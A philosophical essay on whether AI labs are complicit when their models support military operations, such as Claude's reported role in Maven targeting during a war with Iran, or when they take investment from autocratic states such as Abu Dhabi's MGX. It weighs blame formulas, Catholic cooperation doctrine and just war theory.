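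Shared purpose has a particularly strong effect on small contributors' scores. Raising the stake's shared purpose from 0 to 0.1 multiplies its score by eight, to 0.103. A step up in shared purpose always adds at least as much as an equal step up in contribution, because the formula discounts contribution by the badness of the wrong but does not discount shared purpose.

The custom builder's score may also understate its blame. If the company adopted the plan for the strike as its own, Lepora and Goodin would call it a co-principal, and the formula applies only to accomplices.

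### Whether the arithmetic works

Multiplying badness by centrality makes sense because someone who contributed nothing to a terrible wrong should get no blame for how bad it was, and multiplying by zero ensures this. But multiplication also needs numbers whose proportions mean something. Centrality meets this requirement because it is a ratio of probabilities. It is less clear that badness does, since most people can say that a massacre is worse than an unlawful arrest, but few could say how many times worse.

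Two judges can agree about which wrong is worse and still rank the labs differently, because the ranking depends on the exact badness ratings. For example, consider two fully responsible labs that share no purpose with their customers. The first makes a contribution of 0.3 to a wrong with a badness of 0.9, and the second makes a contribution of 0.6 to a wrong with a badness of 0.4, so they score 0.27 and 0.24. If another judge rates the same wrongs 0.8 and 0.5, the scores become 0.24 and 0.30, and the second lab is now more blameworthy. A ceiling of 1 makes badness even harder to rate, because if one unlawful strike rates 0.9, a genocide can be rated at most about a ninth worse.

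Adding shared purpose without weighting it by badness is harder to defend. An enthusiastic lookout for shoplifters scores 1.025 if he has full responsibility and fully shares their purpose, his contribution is 0.5 and the badness of the theft is 0.05. A reluctant supplier whose help is indispensable to a massacre, but who shares none of the killers' purposes, scores only 1 even with every other factor at its maximum. The lookout therefore scores higher, though he clearly does not deserve more blame.

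The formula can be defended for not multiplying shared purpose by contribution, since wanting a wrong to succeed is arguably bad in itself, however little one's help achieves. But it should still multiply shared purpose by badness, since it is surely worse to want a massacre than the theft of a coat. A better formula would be RF × BF × (CF + SP). It gives the lookout 0.075 and leaves the supplier at 1, while the three deals score 0.288, 0.013 and 1.08, in the same order as before. Someone must still decide how much a unit of shared purpose is worth against a unit of contribution. The original formula leaves that open too, since Reagle's summary gives contribution a maximum of 1 but shared purpose only an unspecified "max".

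Both formulas also apply only to cases that pass the threshold test. If the custom system never worked and could not have helped, its builder would be to blame for trying but would not be complicit. The original formula would still give the builder 0.5 for shared purpose, even though the system's contribution would be zero.

Collins and de Haan, in *Interconnected Blameworthiness*, suggest another way to treat shared purpose. They distinguish how much a person is to blame from how many things she is to blame for, and hold that shared intentions increase the number of things. On their view, an engineer who joined in planning a strike might be to blame for what the pilots did as well as for her own code. This seems closer than a bonus of 0.5 to what people mean when they say she was "in on it".

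The formula also has no separate term for special duties, although Lepora and Goodin think these increase blame. If a swimmer drowns at a crowded beach, every competent swimmer who stood by may be to blame, but the lifeguard is more to blame. A safety-focused lab that promised to prevent harm from AI may have a similar duty, depending on exactly what it promised. But the formula could give it the same four scores as a supplier that made no such promise.

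The formula is most useful for finding out why two people disagree about a deal. They may differ over how much the lab contributed or how much it knew. The order of the three deals is fairly secure, but the scores of 1.13 and 0.296 do not establish that building the targeting system is nearly four times as blameworthy as sorting the intelligence.

### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have graded help with wrongdoing for centuries without using numbers. *Avoiding illicit connection with evil* (Flannery, 2021) describes how Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century theologian, adopted an older distinction between formal and material cooperation. *Formal* cooperation is helping with a wrong while intending it, and is always immoral. *Material* cooperation is helping knowingly but without intending the wrong, and may be permissible if it is not too close to the wrong.

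Material cooperation is graded by how close the help is to the wrongful act. *Immediate* material cooperation means taking part in the act itself and, according to Catholic Exchange, is wrong whenever the evil is grave. *Mediate* cooperation is indirect or inessential help, and can be proximate or remote. Rozier (2012) gives the example of an IT worker who repairs a student's internet connection for schoolwork, and the student then uses it to look at pornography. Mediate cooperation is acceptable if there is a proportionate reason and no danger of scandal, which in this tradition means leading others into wrongdoing. The closer the help is to the wrong, the weightier the reason has to be.

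By this test, the passive stake is remote material cooperation, as long as the company doesn't approve of the repression. A fairly modest reason might justify it, provided there is no scandal. The risk of scandal could matter more than the money. If a respected company's acceptance of the investment makes the state's conduct look normal, the Catholic test can count that as scandal. Lepora and Goodin could include it only by showing that the added respectability helps the state continue its repression, which would mean raising the contribution above 0.02.

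Very small contributions are hard for both approaches to handle. According to Farrell, the Catholic ethicist Albino Barrera finds the traditional principle inadequate for harms that whole markets cause, and builds on Kutz instead. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, defends the causal view with the case of Carla, who buys a dress made by child slaves from a huge retailer. Her purchase would matter if enough other customers stayed away, so it contributes to the harm. But Katz accepts that the contribution is probably tiny, and that the case against buying may also have to rest on other moral reasons. Other reasons may matter for the stake too. A score of 0.013 shows that the payments contribute little to the repression, but it does not settle whether it is decent to profit alongside the people responsible.

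Intelligence sorting is mediate material cooperation, and fairly proximate, because officers use the results to choose a target. Justifying it would take a much stronger reason than justifying the stake. Much depends on what the shared purpose of 0.1 consists of. If the company wants the army to defend the country lawfully, it does not intend the unlawful strike. If it wants the strike itself even a little, its cooperation is formal and no reason could justify it. Catholic Answers' *Explaining Ratzinger's Proportionate Reasons* quotes a memorandum in which Joseph Ratzinger, the future Pope Benedict XVI, makes this distinction between two voters. A Catholic who votes for a candidate because he supports abortion cooperates formally, while one who rejects that position but votes for him for other reasons cooperates only remotely and materially. In the formula, the equivalent change in purpose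 might add less than a tenth of a point.

Building the custom system is forbidden cooperation. A company that builds a system for a strike it knows to be unlawful can hardly claim that the strike was no part of its plan, even if it only wanted the fee. NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, a teaching text from a Catholic bioethics centre, applies the same reasoning to a hospital executive who makes a profitable agreement that includes rooms where a partner will perform sterilisations, and classes this as *implicit* formal cooperation. Even if the company's cooperation were only material, it would probably be immediate.

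The two methods therefore rank the deals in the same order but disagree about the worst one. For Lepora and Goodin, a score of 1.13 counts heavily against a deal, but a large enough good could in principle outweigh it. A Catholic theologian would refuse the work whatever the benefit. Refusing is attractive when a company knows exactly what it is building and for whom, but few military contracts describe an unlawful strike. They describe "decision support" or "data fusion", so the company has to judge how close its help comes to the wrong and what reason would justify it. Henry Davis, an English Jesuit cited in the magazine America, thought material cooperation was the hardest principle in moral theology to apply.

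## When supplying a military contributes to a wrong

A company that supplies a military can be complicit only if the military does something wrong, so a charge of complicity depends first on when military force is wrong. This is harder to judge than the case of a getaway driver, who can be sure that robbery is wrong, because soldiers who kill people may be committing a crime or defending a country against one. Pacifists and just war theorists disagree about when force is wrong, and some people think a supplier should leave the question to its elected government.

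### Three views of military force

Pacifists hold that war is always wrong, or at least that any likely war would be. If they are right, almost everything a lab does for an army is suspect, even helping it order spare parts, because armies exist to fight. Software for disaster relief or field hospitals might be an exception. The philosopher Andrew Fiala, in *Thinking Critically about the Iran War*, comes close to this view when he writes that "Peace is not created by engines of destruction", although he also weighs the American government's reasons for that war. Pacifism has a practical advantage for a supplier, which would never have to predict which wars its customer will fight.

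The best objection to pacifism is that people have a right not to be attacked, and somebody has to protect it. James Christensen argues in *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* that states owe their citizens this protection and cannot provide it without weapons. Abolishing weapons everywhere would remove the need, but no state can bring that about, and even if all states agreed to disarm, some might hide their arsenals or rearm later. A pacifist company would also have to refuse to supply Ukraine, just as it would refuse Russia, which few people could accept.

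Just war theorists think a state can be right to use force if it has a good enough reason and fights with restraint. Just Security's *A Primer on Just War Theory and the Iran War* sets out the Catholic version. A legitimate authority must decide to go to war for a just cause, normally defence against aggression, and must really intend to serve that cause. The aggressor's damage must be "lasting, grave, and certain", and other means of stopping it must have failed or be hopeless. The war must also have a serious prospect of success and must not cause worse evils than it removes. Under separate rules of conduct, soldiers must spare civilians, prisoners and the wounded, however good their cause.

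Christensen extends this reasoning to sellers. If states may buy weapons to protect people, someone must be free to sell them, and banning the trade would expose countries that cannot make their own. He does not say that any firm has a duty to sell. But if a country under attack could not defend itself without one company's product, and the company could provide it with little sacrifice, refusing would be hard to justify. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, makes a similar claim when he writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies.

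The right to security also limits what a company may sell and to whom. If nobody may use landmines or nerve gas because they kill indiscriminately, then nobody may profit from enabling their use. Christensen also argues that a state or firm that arms a government which kills its own citizens or attacks other countries becomes complicit in that government's crimes. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States sent large quantities of weapons to Uzbekistan, where torture was systematic according to the State Department's own report for 2006. Christensen thinks such weapons do harm in four ways. They give security forces tools for coercion and killing, strengthen the government against dissidents, strengthen it against foreign states that might intervene, and show that it can keep its partners however it treats people. Only the first requires a weapon, so a language model that sorts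 a police force's files could do harm in the other three ways.

The US government argued that these regimes helped to protect Americans from terrorism. Christensen doubts that the weapons made Americans safer, but his main reply is that a duty to protect people only requires doing so by permissible means. A mother whose child needs a heart transplant may not kill someone for the heart, even though one life would be saved for one lost. Christensen also rejects the excuse that the regimes would have bought their weapons elsewhere. Whether a sale is wrong therefore depends on the buyer's record and what it will probably do with the goods. This test is easy to apply to Uzbekistan but much harder for the United States, whose forces deter attacks on its allies and also, on some accounts, fight unjust wars.

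One objection to just war theory is that suppliers cannot apply it. The evidence for going to war is often secret, and well-informed people who accept the same criteria reach opposite conclusions. Feser (2026), in *Misunderstanding the “just cause” condition of just war doctrine*, holds that a war is justifiable only if it is morally certain, and not merely probable, that it meets the theory's conditions. First Things' *Just War Theory and Epic Fury* instead gives political leaders the benefit of the doubt. A lab's policy team is unlikely to settle this disagreement and has a financial interest in one of the answers. But the objection supports caution more than indifference, because a company can look up its customer's recent conduct without secret intelligence.

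The deferential view avoids this difficulty, because it lets a supplier leave such judgments to a lawful democratic government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expressed this view to his staff in early March 2026, days after the company signed its classified agreement. According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*, he told them they might approve of the strikes on Iran and object to the invasion of Venezuela, but "You don't get to weigh in on that". NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions* reports that the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's advice about the technology but did not want its opinion of military actions. Amodei likewise says that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

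Suppliers have good reasons to leave decisions about war to an elected government. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and the government knows things that its suppliers do not. If every supplier chose which wars to support, unelected executives would control part of the country's defence.

However, the view confuses the government's decision about whether to fight with a company's decision about whether to help. A printer who turns down an order for recruitment posters hasn't overruled the government. Under Catholic just war doctrine, following orders is no defence even for soldiers, who may go to prison if they disobey. A company that volunteered for the work has a weaker claim to that defence than soldiers do.

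"Lawful" is also ambiguous, so a supplier that defers to lawful governments has to decide which law it means. After American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Anderson (2026), in *The Law of Deposing Nicolás Maduro*, pointed to the president's broad authority to use military force, while Chatham House's *The US capture of President Nicolás Maduro* (2026) found no justification for the operation in international law. Deference is more plausible as a presumption that the government is right, which a supplier should drop when the public evidence against a war is strong. But the supplier then has to examine that evidence, as the just war theorist wanted.

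### Selling without knowing the use

All three views are easier to apply to a known operation than to a contract. A company that sells an army a bridge knows roughly what the army will do with it. But nobody could have listed the missions when the four labs agreed in July 2025 to build agents for "a variety of mission areas".

Christensen discusses a similar problem with arming rebels. A state can withdraw air support as soon as the rebels start killing civilians, but it cannot take back rifles it has given them. A language model is more like air support, since a supplier can usually stop providing it. Stopping can still be slow. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily turn on other models in its classified systems. Being able to withdraw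 a model also helps only if the supplier finds out how the customer is using it.

A supplier that doesn't know about a particular use may still be responsible for it. Trusilo and Danks (2024), in *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, argue that developers are responsible for uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they didn't. If you throw a rock at someone's head, you are to blame for the injury even if you refused to think about where the rock would land. But if someone has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger when you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you are not to blame for setting it off, because you couldn't reasonably have foreseen the death.

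They describe four outcomes that the makers of civilian AI can reasonably foresee:

1. People will use it in active conflict, for example by running image-recognition software on a commercial drone to find targets.
2. They will use it to support conflict, through intelligence, logistics and propaganda.
3. Its use will change how the law of armed conflict applies, because civilian systems that help an army may become legitimate targets. Company staff might even become targets too.
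4. States and other groups will use it for hostile acts short of war, such as disinformation campaigns.

This responsibility is only prima facie, and Trusilo and Danks think developers can reduce or even remove it in three ways. The first is to test what a model adds to people's abilities by comparing how well novices and experts, such as college students and military commanders, plan an operation with it. The second is to put digital watermarks in the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its outputs, so that investigators can trace a misused system to its maker. The third is to monitor for conflict-related use and report it through a system that governments would run with advice from industry and civil society.

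These proposals are for civilian products that are later used in war, and Trusilo and Danks exclude systems designed for security work. A lab with a Pentagon contract has less excuse than the developers they have in mind, because it knows the military will use its model. The proposals are also less useful to such a lab. A watermark shows who made a misused model, but here the maker is already known. Reporting misuse to the government achieves little if the government is misusing the model. Testing is more useful, particularly if it shows whether officers make more mistakes with the model than without it.

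A company can also foresee that an army will use its model without foreseeing that the army will use it wrongly. A kitchen shop knows that customers will cut things with the knives it sells, but it has a reason to refuse a sale only when it knows something about the customer that suggests they will misuse the knife. This is why Christensen's test of the buyer's record is needed as well.

### What AI firms told an interviewer

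Many firms seem to find these questions less pressing than philosophers do. Bowne (2023) surveyed 111 American AI firms and interviewed senior people at 15 of them for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. None of the 15 called the ethics of military use an absolute "deal breaker". They worried much more about intellectual property, and one said that giving the government unlimited rights to the firm's technology "would absolutely be a deal breaker".

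In the survey, 76 percent of firms at least somewhat agreed that they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically. Sixty-five percent were at least somewhat comfortable with the Pentagon using their own product for lethal purposes, and 11 percent were uncomfortable to some degree. Several interviewees from start-ups said their firms would not be comfortable with lethal uses even under human control. Others were reassured because the law of armed conflict binds the Pentagon, a position close to the deferential view.

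The sample probably makes the industry look more willing to do military work than it was. Bowne was a serving US military lawyer and recruited largely through LinkedIn, where firms could see his background. Participation was voluntary, and a company that refused military work on principle had little reason to spend an hour discussing how the Pentagon could become a better customer. Of the 15 interviewees, 12 worked for firms that already had Pentagon business. Bowne finished the study in February 2023, before the large labs signed the contracts at issue here.

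One interviewee from a large firm would happily sell the Pentagon the equivalent of cars but would hesitate over tanks. The interviewee said the firm could supply translation or computer vision, and what the military then did with them on a drone was "up to you". Lepora and Goodin draw a similar distinction between an inventor and a consultant who customises a system. But this distinction is much less reassuring for language models, because an army can use the ordinary version to plan an attack.

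### The raid on Caracas

On 3 January 2026, US forces bombed targets in Caracas, captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores, and took them to the United States. Venezuela's defence ministry put the dead at 83, according to AInauten's *US military used Anthropic’s AI model Claude in Venezuela raid, report says*. Claude's part in the raid is known only from unnamed sources, who told the Wall Street Journal that the military had used it through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US used Anthropic’s Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). Anthropic said that it could not comment on any specific operation and that all uses must comply with its policies, according to Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro in US military raid*.

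The reports leave open how Claude was used. It may have helped to choose what to bomb, or it may have summarised Venezuelan news. Axios reported, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, that Anthropic contacted Palantir to raise concerns about the model's use. Anthropic disputes that it meant to signal disapproval of any operation, and Scientific American describes the contact as an executive asking whether the military had used the technology at all. The question alarmed the Pentagon and worsened a contract dispute. If Scientific American's account is right, this is a clear example of open-ended supply, because Anthropic had to ask its own reseller whether its model had been used in an attack on a foreign capital.

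Most of the just war writers who judged the raid condemned it. Just Security's primer finds that American force against Venezuela violated just war doctrine as well as international law. National Catholic Register's *Just-War Case for Removing Venezuela’s Maduro Falls Short, Catholic Scholars Say* reports that specialists in the Catholic tradition found the moral case weak. Crisis Magazine's *Unjust War Theory* (2026) grants that Maduro ran an authoritarian regime, but points out that this does not make the violence permissible under just war theory.

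The Conservative's *Why the Venezuela Operation was Legal and Moral* (2026) defends the raid as the arrest of two people wanted under American warrants, and therefore not a war. But calling it an arrest makes the deaths harder to justify, because police may not bomb a city to serve a warrant, and the rules on when they may kill are much stricter than those for soldiers.

If the critics are right, there was a principal wrong, and whether Anthropic was complicit depends on facts that nobody has published. The company also had some warning about its customer. In December 2025, Catholic World Report's *Would a U.S. war against Venezuela be just?* noted that US forces appeared to have killed the survivors of an earlier attack when they no longer posed a threat. One such report is a good reason for a supplier to start asking questions, though it would not oblige the supplier to leave.

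### The war with Iran

Much more is known about AI in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The US military struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officials have said openly that they relied on the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform built by Palantir. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other intelligence on a single map. Computer-vision models mark possible targets, and an officer can pick one, compare the available aircraft or missiles, and order the strike from the same screen.

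Anthropic's models have powered the language functions in Maven, according to CSIS. These functions let an analyst question the data in plain English. A former Maven official says language models can also find patterns across thousands of detections and help develop courses of action. An official at the Pentagon's mapping agency credits them with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

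The evidence that officers used Claude in this war comes mainly from press reports. Five people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the US military was using Maven in its operations and that Claude partly powers Maven (reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Wall Street Journal listed "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" among Claude's uses (quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*).

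Reports differ on how close Claude came to choosing targets. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets, with coordinates and priority rankings. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) says that Claude does not recommend targets directly. It describes Claude as an add-on that links Maven's other parts and makes them easier to use, and says that much of Maven is older than any language model. Both reports may be accurate, since the first uses "the system" to mean Maven as a whole. But calling Claude an interface may understate its role. If it makes targeting several times faster, it contributes to the pace of the whole campaign, even if the military could have carried out any single strike without it.

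Whether that pace was good depends largely on whether the war was just. Just Security's primer concludes that it was not, since Iran posed no imminent threat to the United States and negotiations were still under way. Pattison, in *The Ethics of Intervention in Iran*, argues that the war fails every traditional criterion for a just war and is worse than the 2003 invasion of Iraq, partly because the attackers had no clear plan for regime change and no commitment to repair the damage afterwards. Feser wrote in March that the injustice of the war had become even more obvious since it began.

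First Things was more sympathetic, arguing that Iran had been fighting the United States on and off for decades, that the main American aims were limited, and that it would be unwise to judge the war confidently. But it published this in the first days of the war, when it could still say the attacks showed restraint. President Trump later threatened to bomb Iran "back to the Stone Age". The critics have the stronger case, though a fair-minded person might not have been certain in the first week.

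If the war was unjust, a supplier cannot escape blame by showing that its model identified only genuine military targets, because destroying them quickly still advanced the war. Many just war theorists excuse ordinary soldiers who follow the rules of war while fighting for an unjust cause, since soldiers must obey orders and know little about the reasons for a war. That excuse is weaker for a company, which has more freedom to refuse and more time to think.

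If the war was just, the question narrows to particular strikes, above all the one on a girls' school in Minab, which killed more than 170 people. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, and American intelligence records were out of date. Officials blamed human error, and Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a part. In Defense One's view, the system produced targets faster than people could check them. If so, Claude may have helped to cause the deaths by speeding up targeting, even if it never processed the school's location. But a model could in principle also have caught the mistake by comparing the old map with newer images, so the strike alone does not show that AI made such errors more likely.

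Anthropic could not have foreseen this particular war when it signed its July 2025 contract, but it knew about the war when it offered to continue its support. On 5 March, a few days after the bombing began and when reports of the school strike were already public, Amodei (2026) offered in *Where things stand with the Department of War* to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, so that troops would not lose important tools "in the middle of major combat operations". He had a serious reason, since removing software from a targeting system overnight could endanger soldiers and civilians. That reason supports a short and careful handover, but he offered to continue for as long as the transition took, so the offer needs a separate defence.

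## What is wrong with taking an autocratic government's money

People who object to a lab taking an autocratic government's money may have any of five wrongs in mind. Each depends on different facts, so an objection that succeeds against one investment may fail against another.

| Possible wrong | What the lab does | What would have to be true of the investment |
|---|---|---|
| Enriching a wrongdoer | Makes the government richer than it would otherwise be | The government earns more than it would have elsewhere, and either uses the extra to do wrong or does not deserve it |
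| Lending it a good name | Makes people less troubled by what the government has done | People notice the association, and it changes how they think about the abuses |
| Profiting from past wrongs | Gains from the proceeds of a wrong | The government got the money wrongly, and the lab knew this or should have known |
| Giving it access to technology | Supplies tools, hardware or know-how along with the shares | The government gets something it could not easily get otherwise, and will probably misuse it |
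| Becoming dependent on it | Comes to need the government's goodwill | The government can withhold something the lab needs, and the lab would change its conduct to keep it |

Only some of these are complicity. A lab can help a government commit further wrongs by providing it with money, respectability or technology. But a lab that profits from a past wrong contributes nothing to it, and one that becomes dependent on the money mainly risks compromising its own future conduct.

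### How Anthropic came to take Gulf money

In early 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, which had cost $500 million and were by then worth more than $1 billion. Anthropic's founders took no part in the sale but could reject potential investors. The company ruled out Saudi buyers because of national security concerns, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*.

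They did not rule out the rest of the Gulf. CNBC reported that a company owned by Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, had agreed to buy about $500 million of the shares. DAMAC, Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani's firm, bought another $50 million, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. Anthropic received none of this money, because FTX was the seller. Still, the episode suggests that Anthropic objected to Saudi Arabia in particular, not to autocracies in general.

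In July 2025 Amodei told staff in a Slack message, which WIRED obtained, that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. The American Bazaar quotes him as writing, "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are." He acknowledged that the money would enrich "dictators" and give their governments "some soft power" over the company, since a company that hopes for more investment finds it harder to refuse potential investors. He also expected accusations of hypocrisy, but The Intercept reports that he called these a "Comms Headache" and blamed "very stupid" commentators.

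Amodei's main reason for seeking Gulf investment was the amount of money available. According to Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI*, the Gulf had $100 billion or more to invest, and he thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without access to it. That was more than the whole company had been worth four months earlier, in March 2025, when its value was $61.5 billion (Fortune, 2026). WIRED reported that in the memo he wanted a purely financial investment and still opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf, which he believed most of his competitors would accept.

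Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, bought into the $13 billion round that September and into both of the 2026 rounds, according to Zawya. MGX co-led the February 2026 round with four other firms (Anthropic, 2026) and joined the larger one in May. Varghese reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that MGX already had a stake before February and bought more shares when Anthropic went public on 19 November.

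By the close of trading that day, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. *Anthropic创纪录IPO助阿布扎比AI投资机构MGX浮盈200亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (界面), reports that this would make MGX one of Anthropic's largest institutional investors, excluding founders and strategic shareholders. At Anthropic's market value of roughly $1.7 trillion, a gain of that size implies a stake of at least 1.2 percent, which is small, as The Intercept had guessed in the summer.

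MGX is also closer to the Emirati government's abuses than an ordinary state pension fund would be, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is responsible for much of the government's spying. He is Abu Dhabi's national security and intelligence chief and also chairs G42. The Intercept cites news reports and academic research linking him to campaigns to hack the phones of dissidents and human rights advocates. An engineer who had worked at G42 told WIRED that AI analysed every conversation on the messaging app ToTok for anything the government considered suspicious. The Emirates ban political parties, and anyone whose speech causes "damage to national unity" risks life imprisonment or death.

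### Enriching a wrongdoer

MGX's gain is a hundred times the ceiling on Anthropic's Pentagon contract, but it is hard to connect to any particular act of repression. Abu Dhabi's state funds already held well over a trillion dollars, and hacking a dissident's phone costs almost nothing by comparison. A government that can already afford all the spies it wants is unlikely to hire more because its shares have gone up. This is why the hypothetical passive stake scored so low on Lepora and Goodin's formula.

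The government's net gain is also smaller than $20 billion, because MGX would otherwise have invested the money somewhere else, perhaps in another AI company. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026) reports that MGX raised most or all of its fund of nearly $50 billion from outside investors, so some of the profit may belong to them.

Someone can object to enriching a wrongdoer without predicting what he will do next. If a retired torturer lives on an island and will never hurt anyone again, a business partner who makes him rich puts nobody in danger. But the torturer's victims could reasonably be disgusted, because he is getting rich while he still owes them compensation. On this view, the size of the gain matters a good deal, and $20 billion is a large gain for a government that owes something to the people it has locked up.

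According to The Decoder, Amodei answered that a company would struggle to operate if it insisted that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success". He is right about that principle. A bakery cannot investigate everyone who buys its bread, and almost anyone can profit from a company's shares once they trade on Nasdaq. But his critics could rely on a less strict principle, that a company should not choose a known wrongdoer as an investor when it is free to choose someone else. Private companies routinely choose their investors, and Anthropic kept operating after turning away the Saudis.

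### Lending a good name

Kyle Fruh, Alfred Archer and Jake Wojtowicz (2023) examine a similar worry about football clubs and tournaments in *Sportswashing*. They define sportswashing as using an association with sport, usually by hosting an event or owning a club, to subvert how people attend to a moral violation for which the sportswasher is responsible. A state can do this by distracting people from the violation or making it seem normal or less serious. Their examples include Qatar's hosting of the 2022 men's World Cup despite its treatment of migrant workers, and Saudi Arabia's ownership of Newcastle United.

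In their view, the gravest wrong is the injustice that sportswashing helps to continue, but they also identify two wrongs specific to the practice. It corrupts a sporting heritage that people value, and it makes athletes, coaches, journalists and fans complicit. A state needs these participants for sportswashing to work. People are more likely to forget about a jailed dissident when a striker scores in the last minute and fifty thousand people start singing than when a fund's name appears on a share register. The striker's goal helps the owners even if he dislikes them and wants only to win.

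Much of this applies poorly to a minority stake in an AI company. Few Claude users have heard of MGX, and fewer still feel any loyalty to it. The stake has also brought Abu Dhabi some bad publicity, since The Intercept used it as a reason to describe Emirati repression at length. Fruh, Archer and Wojtowicz's definition also depends on what the state is using the association for. MGX has an obvious financial reason to own Anthropic shares, though a government can want both profit and respectability.

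The comparison works better for a smaller audience of officials, bankers and technology executives, who do notice who co-leads a $30 billion funding round. The investment probably makes the government seem normal to them. Anthropic's February announcement lists MGX alongside D. E. Shaw Ventures and Founders Fund, as if it were just another investment firm. MGX has also used Anthropic's reputation for safety. Varghese reports that MGX said the May round would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". Investing in Anthropic therefore lets an intelligence chief's fund present itself as a patron of AI safety.

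If sportswashing corrupts a club's heritage, taking an autocratic government's money may similarly lead people to hear "safety" as a word that companies and governments use to look good. That would harm a safety-focused lab and others working on AI safety. But there is little evidence so far that Anthropic's name has made anyone less concerned about Emirati prisons, and without that effect the lab has given Abu Dhabi little more than an opportunity to improve its reputation.

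### Profiting from past wrongs

The dispute over tainted money is much older than the AI industry. In 1905 the American minister Washington Gladden attacked his church's mission board for accepting $100,000 from John D. Rockefeller, whose oil company had ruined many of its competitors. Gladden thought Rockefeller had made his fortune by plunder and that the church should not share in it. Defenders of such gifts usually say that guilt does not pass with money from one owner to the next, and that the money will do more good in a mission or a hospital than in the donor's bank account.

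This defence works much better for gifts than for investments. When Rockefeller gave the board $100,000, he had $100,000 less. An investor hands over money to get more back, and MGX has done extremely well. A lab can still argue that it puts the capital to good use, but not that it is taking the money away from a bad owner.

People can also call money "tainted" either because it was wrongly obtained or because its owner has done wrong. A burglar's stolen cash is tainted in the first sense. If he also works in a shoe shop, his salary is clean even though he is a burglar. Similarly, most of the abuses that critics attribute to the Emirati government are not the source of its money. Locking up a dissident earns nothing, and Abu Dhabi's fortune comes largely from oil.

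The philosopher Leif Wenar argues in *Blood Oil* (2016) that a country's natural resources belong to its people. Rulers may sell them only if the people could find out about the sales, discuss them and stop them without suffering for it. Otherwise the rulers are selling stolen goods. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom, gives the Emirates 18 points out of 100, so they would have trouble passing this test. On Wenar's view, the oil money that MGX invests would be tainted in the first sense, and Anthropic would be like a shopkeeper who accepts cash he has good reason to think is stolen.

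One reply to Wenar is that Emirati citizens get a generous share of the oil wealth and might well approve of how their rulers manage it, but that is very hard to find out when the government imprisons its critics. A better reply is that his argument covers far more than AI companies. By his reasoning, anyone who buys petrol refined from an autocracy's oil is also buying stolen goods, and the banks, airlines and football clubs that take the proceeds are taking stolen money. This does not refute him, but people who use his argument against Anthropic should be prepared to apply it very widely.

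Zoe Rahwan and Christina Leuker (2023), in *When Tainted Money Should Fund Public Goods*, surveyed US laypeople and professional fundraisers about this kind of dilemma. Such a survey shows what people accept, but that doesn't settle what is right. If most people approved of a museum keeping a thief's donation, the owner of the stolen money would still have just as strong a claim to it. Fundraisers also have a professional interest in being allowed to accept donations. The survey answers are better evidence about reputational risk, because an organisation that knows what the public will tolerate can guess how much trouble a donor will cause. Opinions about gifts to good causes may also not apply to investors who expect a profit.

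### Giving access to technology

OpenAI's dealings with Abu Dhabi include infrastructure as well as investment. MGX co-led the company's $122 billion funding round, the fund's fifth follow-on investment in OpenAI according to Varghese, and had already helped finance OpenAI's American data centres. In May 2025 OpenAI also announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and that OpenAI and the software company Oracle would operate.

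A shareholder gets money and perhaps some information about the business, while a host government has the chips on its own soil, and possibly the weights of the models that run on them. The government could seize the equipment, spy on it or threaten to cut off the electricity. Local engineers will also learn how to build and run such a site. The deal makes OpenAI more dependent on the government than an investment would, because a gigawatt of power takes much longer to replace than an investor.

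OpenAI can point out that it and Oracle, both American companies, would run the cluster, and that the United States can set conditions on exports of advanced chips. Hospitals, banks and schools would probably account for much of the use. The deal is seriously wrong only if the state gets control of the machines, or can use them for the kind of surveillance that people have linked to G42. But it is strange for OpenAI to present the project as part of a programme to spread "democratic AI" when its partner country has no legal political parties.

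Amodei drew the line at roughly this point. He was willing to take the Gulf's money but thought it dangerous to let authoritarian governments host the largest training clusters. Anthropic also has a smaller access problem, since G42 and MGX appear to have set up their systems to use Claude, as any paying customer can. Nobody is wronged if their staff use Claude to compare office leases, but if an intelligence service used it to sort through intercepted messages, Anthropic would be helping with repression as a supplier, and selling the shares would not fix that.

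### Dependence and the passive stake

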